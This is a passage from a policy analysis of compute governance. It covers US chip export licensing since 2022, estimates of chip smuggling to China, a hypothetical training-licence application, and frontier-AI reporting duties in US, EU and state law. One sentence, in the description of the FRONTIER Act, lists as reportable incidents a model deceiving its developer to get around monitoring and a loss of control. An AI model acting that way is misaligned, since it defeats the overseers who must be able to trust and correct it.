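The reply works well for a university supercomputer, whose users want to publish, but much less well for a national frontier project. Such a project would probably have military uses and valuable secrets, and its managers would be under pressure to beat a foreign rival. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position in 1949. A national frontier project would need a separate safety regulator, a legal duty to inform the legislature and a right for injured people to sue. Lawmakers would have to secure all of these before the project became too important to interrupt.

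## Licences to export chips, build clusters and train models

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Anyone who needs one has to apply, explain what they intend to do and wait for an answer, so a company must account for itself before it acts. The forum it answers to is the official who can refuse the licence.

Several weaker duties resemble licensing. Registration means putting a company or a cluster on an official list. Notification means telling an authority about a particular act, such as the start of a training run. Certification means having an assessor confirm that a product or site meets a standard. A company that has registered or given notice can usually go ahead if the authority does nothing, but an applicant for a licence must wait for approval.

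Governments license banking and weapons. The founders of an American bank need a charter, and regulators first ask whether they have enough capital, competent managers and a realistic business plan. A company that exports missiles needs permission from the State Department.

A government could license the export of chips, the operation of a large cluster or the start of a large training run. To get an export licence, a seller must answer questions about the foreign buyer, but export licensing does not affect data centres at home. A cluster licence would apply to whoever operates the machines, whatever the machines are used for. A training licence would apply to a developer for one project. The United States has licensed exports of AI chips since 2022, and nearly all the evidence about licensing compute comes from those controls.

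### Chip export licensing since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides on these licences. In October 2022 it began requiring them for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections between chips and fell just outside the limits. A year later BIS announced new rules to close such loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) described. BIS also began requiring a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid licensing by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023.

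In January 2025, during President Biden's last days in office, BIS issued a much broader regulation called the AI diffusion rule. It extended licensing to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies, and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 H100s each until 2027. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025), it also covered the weights of closed AI models and offered special authorisations to data centres that met security requirements. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

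The administration also relaxed its policy on China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. Applicants must show, among other things, that making the chips will not take factory capacity from American customers, that the buyer has adequate security, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips' performance.

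### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 16 November BIS filed a rule that greatly narrows this exemption, and it took effect three days later, before the public could comment.

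BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as based there if its ultimate parent is. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

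"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure the AI Overwatch Act also uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this total covers a single data centre or several that work together as one. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than a twentieth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. At 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore covers clusters far too small for frontier training. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training a large model but could work well for inference.

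The rule still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that bought them for other customers must get a licence before it starts providing significant computing power to covered companies. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users of a shopping site or social network. This exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

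Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Under American export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely ignore signs that a customer is a front. But a seller may see only a chain of holding companies, some in countries that keep ownership secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on sellers to make the first checks, although a seller earns money only if the customer passes.

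Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objected that BIS had not set out its evidence for choosing each country, which makes the choices difficult to challenge.

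Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, or they may "face future export restrictions". Because they must have the licence by then, they need to apply by mid-December if BIS takes as long as its 2025 average of 62 days. Some of these operators signed their contracts when BIS's published position was that cloud access needed no licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

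It is also unclear who should answer for the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. A congressional committee that wanted to know why Brazil was on the list might have to question three bodies.

### Chips that reached China without a licence

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate a total of about 660,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power.

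The diversion method starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and journalists have described as missing or sent to China. Epoch reduces this figure for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then increases it for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

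The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. This gives a median estimate of 700,000. Epoch took much of the method from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, with a claimed stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

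| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on CNAS's work, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. About nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations comes from two cases, one concerning employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other concerning Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet tested most of the evidence.

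Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as recording goods that pass through a third country differently.

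The research group C4ADS (2026) looked for individual transactions and found far smaller amounts. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These records are good evidence that the smuggling routes exist, but they cannot show how much goes through them.

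The controls seem to have made large clusters scarcer and more expensive in China, while still letting determined buyers get a substantial number of chips. Even Epoch's central estimate, about 3% of the world's AI compute, does not mean that licensing has failed. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Chinese companies would probably have bought many more at the ordinary price if they could.

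### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. In the indictment, they identify $510 million of servers as having reached China. Epoch notes that prosecutors made the allegations public long after BIS stopped shipments to the front company. Convictions may deter other smugglers, but they do not recover chips that have already been smuggled.

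Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia had faced charges over the matter by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The suspicion rests largely on a discrepancy in chip numbers. According to press reports that Epoch cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not check. Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none went to China.

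The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over and opened a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence of an offence, but issued a warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

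The case shows a gap in the earlier system, whatever investigators conclude. A seller generally needed no licence to supply a company in Singapore unless the company's headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but the corporate structure is opaque. Whether an official reviewed a sale in advance therefore depended on the seller's judgement about who owned the buyer. Under the November rule, an official would review a sale like this regardless of the seller's judgement, which is an improvement if BIS has enough staff.

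### Staff shortages and slow decisions

In 2024, BIS's licensing branch had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, while its enforcement branch had grown by 76 positions to 247. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office, reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS (2025) told Congress in its 2026 budget request that its enforcement officers were handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each. The Commerce Department has since lost about a fifth of its staff, according to a letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July.

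BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in the 2023 fiscal year and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Most did not involve AI chips. Even if everyone in the licensing branch had worked only on applications, each person would have had about 170 to decide. Early in 2025, managers told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause reportedly lasted months.

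US export licence decisions took an average of 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, and the number of decisions fell by nearly 20%, according to official figures in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). An average for completed applications leaves out those still waiting, so it can understate the delay. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, 56% of exporters reported average waits of more than 180 days. But the survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

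BIS is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. Applications are not approved automatically when BIS misses that deadline, so an official can in effect refuse a licence by not acting on the application. The applicant then has no decision to appeal and no reasons to dispute. According to Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill introduced in April 2026 would make BIS explain any delay beyond 120 days and publish quarterly figures for Congress, with an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

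Licensing can be slow without being careful. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce Department officials say the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. The department disputes this, pointing to prosecutions and record fines. Both accounts could be true if the agency is overstretched and pursues a few big cases while neglecting the rest.

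### Who would license clusters and training runs

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The framework that senators Blumenthal and Hawley published that September would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before release, controls on data and the reporting of harmful incidents. Neither proposal gave much detail on procedure, which would largely determine whether licensing held anyone to account.

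The data centre's operator is the natural applicant for a cluster licence, because large sites are few and inspectors can find them. The operator would have to show that it knows its customers, protects the models on its machines and can stop a job. The developer should apply for the licence to train a model, since a cloud company may know little about the project.

An official considering an export licence can investigate the buyer, who already exists. A training licence has to depend mainly on the developer's precautions, because nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do until someone has trained it. Bank regulators similarly cannot know whether a new bank will fail. They can require the bank to hold capital that absorbs its losses, but no reserve of money would absorb the harm from a catastrophic model.

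One technical agency or several departments could decide whether to grant a licence. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can appeal a disagreement as far as the president. Involving several departments makes it harder for one official to do an applicant a favour, but it also adds delay and lets each department blame the others.

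Congress should list the lawful grounds for refusing a licence. These might include inadequate security, the lack of a credible plan to test for dangerous abilities, false statements and serious breaches of an earlier licence. A regulator should not be able to refuse a licence because it dislikes the model's likely politics or wants to protect an established company.

The appeals process for export licences is a poor model for training licences. BIS must tell an applicant that it intends to refuse and allow 20 days for a reply. After a refusal, the applicant can appeal to a senior official in the same department, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rules out most ordinary review by the courts. That may be tolerable for a single sale to a foreign buyer, but it would give officials far too much power over an American company whose whole business depended on permission to train models.

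### One application from start to finish

Suppose Congress requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. Larch, an imaginary start-up, wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 rented H100s. At 40% of the chips' rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take about 88 days and, at $2 an hour for each chip, cost about $420 million.

1. Larch applies for a training licence. The cloud company already has a cluster licence, which forbids it to start a run this large until it has seen Larch's.
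2. Larch describes the model's purpose, its training data, the planned amount of compute and who will be able to copy the weights. It also explains which dangerous abilities it will test for, and what result would make it stop.
3. The agency has 45 days to decide. Its engineers find that 200 employees could copy the weights, and that Larch plans no tests until training is over.
4. The agency gives notice that it intends to refuse, citing the statutory grounds of poor security and inadequate testing. Larch cuts access to 15 people and hires outside testers. The agency then grants the licence on condition that Larch pauses for tests after each 10^26 operations and asks permission to continue if a result exceeds a stated limit.
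5. Larch thinks the first pause is pointless and appeals to a panel outside the agency, and after that to a federal court. The court asks whether the agency had evidence for the condition and legal authority to impose it. Meanwhile, Larch can start training if it observes the condition.

The 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day to rent, so Larch should apply before it starts paying for them. If it rented them first and the decision took 62 days, the average for export licences in 2025, the wait would cost almost $300 million. A deadline that officials can ignore would therefore seriously threaten the company.

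Larch could also try to avoid the process by splitting its project into four runs of 7.5 × 10^25 operations, each continuing from the last. To prevent this, the law would have to count connected runs together, but it would still miss many improvements that developers make after the main run, such as fine-tuning. A cluster licence would catch more of this work because its conditions would apply to every job on the site, though the operator might not understand what each customer was doing. A government that could introduce only one type of licence should probably choose the cluster licence, because clusters are harder to disguise than training runs.

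### The case against licensing

Licensing would burden new companies most, because an established developer can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over many models. Banking provides some evidence. More than 100 banks opened in the United States in a typical year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened from 2009 to 2013, after regulators became stricter. Yet economists at the Federal Reserve calculated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without new regulation, mainly because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking unprofitable.

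The paperwork would be a small burden for a company already spending $420 million on one training run. If the government lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, licensing would reach universities and small firms, for which the burden would be much greater. This is a good reason to start with a high threshold and make officials justify every reduction.

Critics of Altman's proposal suspected that OpenAI wanted a licence its smaller rivals could not get. Even without such a motive, a new agency would need to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would license. Its standards could easily end up resembling those companies' existing practices. Congress could restrict officials from moving straight to a licensed company and require the agency to publish its refusals and waiting times by size of applicant. These measures would make favouritism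 easier to see, but the agency would still depend on the companies it licenses for most of its experts.

Officials can abuse their discretion over licences even if no company has captured the agency. BIS moved some exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review without a new vote in Congress, and in 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government part of its revenue from China in return for licences. A government with similar discretion over domestic licences could reward a developer whose owner supported the president. The usual protections are narrow grounds for refusal, written reasons and independent appeals. But an agency with a short list of grounds may be unable to stop a project that is dangerous in a way Congress did not foresee.

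American developers would probably also argue that a training licence violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software abroad. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get a prompt decision from a court. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court settled the question.

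Training a model is less like publishing than what Bernstein did, and a judge might treat it as an industrial activity. A licence that depends on electricity, chips and security would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that depends on what a model might say. Congress would also have to create the licensing system explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, so BIS probably could not use its power over exports to license training inside the United States.

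## Duties to report large training runs and clusters

A company under a reporting duty must tell an authority what it is doing but does not need permission to do it. If the United States had a reporting duty instead of licences, Larch could send the agency a form and start training the same day. Officials could not decide which projects went ahead.

Officials who learn of a run from a report can use powers they already have, such as issuing a subpoena or opening a criminal investigation. A company that must describe its safety tests has to consider whether it has any. A false statement in a report is also usually easier to prove than recklessness. But in Bovens's terms, a report completes only the first stage of accountability. Someone must also read it, question the company and be able to act on the answers.

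### What banks report and how much anyone reads

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 created one of the largest reporting systems in the world. An American bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. It must also file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days, if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Police and prosecutors can search FinCEN's database. The bank may not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report.

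Neither report stops the transaction. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, a leak of more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports covering about $2 trillion. Banks had often kept moving money for customers after reporting them.

In the 2023 fiscal year FinCEN received 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports. It has about 300 employees, so it relies on computers and on investigators in other agencies to find the reports that matter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5% of recent cash reports. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby, investigators had followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of the suspicious activity reports it filed.

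Those figures make the system look more wasteful than it is. An investigator can use a report without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody opens for three years may later help to convict someone. In an earlier GAO survey of six federal agencies, an estimated 72% of investigators had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. The database works well for people who already have a suspect. A regulator of frontier AI would mostly want to be alerted to things it was not looking for, and the database is much worse at that.

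Banks file so many reports partly because they risk far larger penalties for missing suspicious transactions than for filing useless reports. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to violations of the act and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored. The economist Előd Takáts has compared the result to crying wolf, because banks report more harmless transactions as fines rise, and the authorities learn less from each report.

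The $10,000 threshold also works less well than it once did, because inflation has brought more and more ordinary transactions above it. The Treasury set it in 1972, when $10,000 was worth more than $75,000 is today. Customers can try to stay under the threshold by splitting a deposit into smaller ones, which Congress made a crime in 1986.

There would be far fewer reports on frontier AI, since only a few dozen developers can afford the largest training runs. An agency could read every one, but it would struggle to understand them without engineers who can tell a serious safety test from a superficial one. The agency could still get too many reports if lawmakers define reportable incidents loosely. A developer that runs millions of AI agents, and risks a heavy fine for each failure to report, might report every odd piece of behaviour.

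### How to count the operations

Most reporting laws for AI begin with a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which the duties apply. For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of how much a training run uses:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training data. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

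Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and less than half the 10^26 that most American laws and bills use. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds.

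The developer knows these numbers, but an outsider may not. Someone who knows only the hardware can estimate the most that a cluster could have done:

Cluster output = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the cluster achieves in practice. If 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly an H100's at 16-bit precision), run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. They pass the European threshold in three days and the American one in 29. An official who receives quarterly reports about past training could therefore learn of a run two months after it ended, so a report has to cover planned training to be useful as a warning.

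### The American order that covered clusters

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any model they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industry. Companies had to describe their training activities, their security, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies with a large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

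The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress used the same figure to define a "covered data center".

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would give notice of any covered training run or cluster they planned within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. Many reporting laws lack this second step, which would have had BIS do more than collect filings. BIS expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies, so it could feasibly have read the answers.

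President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finalised the rule. A new president can end a duty that rests on a predecessor's order. American developers now have no general duty to tell the federal government when they start a large training run in the United States.

### Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking account of its abilities and how many people use it, and it publishes a list of the models it has designated.

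Providers of these models must also evaluate them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including the amount of compute used in training. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, order a model off the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, about as much as Google's parent had in 2025, the maximum fine is $12 billion.

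California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.25% of the cost of Larch's training run.

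New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with a federal draft, the act requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also keep the state informed about who owns them. Illinois's legislature passed a similar bill in 2026, SB 315, that would require outside audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

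The state laws use compute to determine who must report, but they require very little information about it. A developer can comply with SB 53 without disclosing how many chips it has, where they are or when its next run will begin. The laws are therefore useful to people worried about dangerous models, but much less useful for tracking who is accumulating computing power.

Companies have some good reasons to keep such details private. A public list of the largest clusters would help thieves and saboteurs as well as legislators, which is why the 2023 scheme kept its reports confidential. Forced publication can also raise constitutional problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because that part probably compelled them to express opinions. A rule that makes companies publish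 chip counts is less open to this objection than one that makes them publish their views on acceptable risk.

### Bills before Congress

In June 2026 representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It kept the threshold of 10^26 but exempted any developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was $50 million or less. Developers would have had 15 days to report an incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The draft would also have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

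Its sponsors replaced it in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which dropped the general revenue exemption and cut the deadline to 72 hours. The incidents include loss of control, theft of a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

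The bill has three tiers of developers. Everyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish a report on each model they release. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send officials a summary of the risks from using their models internally. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

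Large developers must also register with a new under secretary of commerce, who would publish a list of their names. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that spends more than $1 billion on AI. Most other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day each.

The sponsors seem to have avoided the most obvious weakness of the bank reports by requiring the under secretary to review every report that a developer submits. State attorneys general can choose to receive the incident and risk reports too, and those who do can sue over violations. Congress gets only an annual summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed. If a developer reported five serious incidents, the under secretary and some state attorneys general would know, but voters and most members of Congress might not.

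The bill would also override the state laws that inspired it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's preemption clause targets statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Companies would have one set of rules, but an appointee of the commerce secretary would receive the main reports and write many of the regulations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to preemption and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That omission matters a great deal in a reporting law, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is missing.

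In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The agency could test the model and offer advice, but it could not block the release or require fixes. Developers that refused access could face fines of at least $100,000 a day. Developers would also have to enter their models in a public registry. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Warner's office, describes a separate public database for voluntary incident reports.

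Warner's bill would go well beyond reporting by requiring developers to provide the model's weights and the software to run it. The NSA could then find out for itself what a model can do, but there would be another copy of the weights for thieves to target. The current federal arrangement, under an executive order of June 2026, is voluntary.

Senate negotiators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and, like the FRONTIER Act, override state AI laws.

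| Measure | Trigger | What companies must report or provide | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 a second | Confidential reports to BIS on training, security, tests and clusters | Under the Defense Production Act, $10,000 and a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025; rule never finalised |
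| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notice, documents and incident reports to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | Published framework and model reports; confidential incident reports to the state | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar, plus ownership filings | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
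| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations and $50 million revenue | Published framework and model reports; incident reports to a federal centre | $1 million per violation per day | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Published framework and model reports; confidential incident reports to the Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day for most duties | Introduced, not passed |
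| Warner's bill | Dangerous capability | Model access for the NSA; public registry | No maximum; at least $100,000 a day | Introduced, not passed |

House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). King & Spalding thought Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

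### What an environmental report would reveal

Some bills would require data centres to file reports because of the power and water they use. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in June 2026, covers AI sites above 50 megawatts. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and everything except confidential commercial information would be public. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new bill had not passed either chamber by late November.

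The 50-megawatt threshold happens to suit compute oversight fairly well. A site that size can power at most about 40,000 H100s, by Sastry and colleagues' figures. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take at least 72 days to perform 10^26 operations. The bill would therefore cover most single sites capable of frontier training, along with many that only serve customers.

If the reports gave each site's electricity use, researchers could estimate its capacity much more accurately than they can from leaks and investor calls, and could see when a site expanded. But the reports would not list chips or training runs, and an annual report would come too late to warn anyone about a particular run.

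Under the bill, the EPA would first ask an operator to file a missing report, and could impose a penalty only if the report was more than six months late. The bill sets no penalty amount and gives the agency no extra money.

A second Warner bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would cover all data centres of 25 megawatts or more. New sites would have to estimate their electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. The bill would also void confidentiality agreements that prevent these disclosures, which would help residents who now learn of a developer's plans too late. Knowing violations could cost $100,000 a day, but it is unclear who would collect the money. Warner's office says the Energy Department and the EPA could fine companies, whereas King & Spalding found that the bill itself did not name a federal enforcer.

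### Models that stay below the line

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, more developers cross it, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, two AI governance researchers, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Better algorithms also let equally capable models stay below the threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Llama 3 405B after two years with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European limit.

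Lawmakers have been more worried about covering too many developers than too few. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The act also tells the under secretary to take better algorithms into account, although these would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction without a new law, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states.

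A relative threshold would stay useful for longer than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but a developer would have to know roughly how much computing power its largest rival had used. The rule could also stop covering a dangerous model because someone built a bigger one.

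SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) toward the original run's total. Larch could not escape the reporting duty by dividing its run into four. But fine-tuning takes so little compute that including it barely changes the total, even when the fine-tuning greatly changes what the model can do.

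In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of improvement that don't require a better underlying model. Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how far the law holds developers responsible for what others build with their models, but their examples are persuasive.

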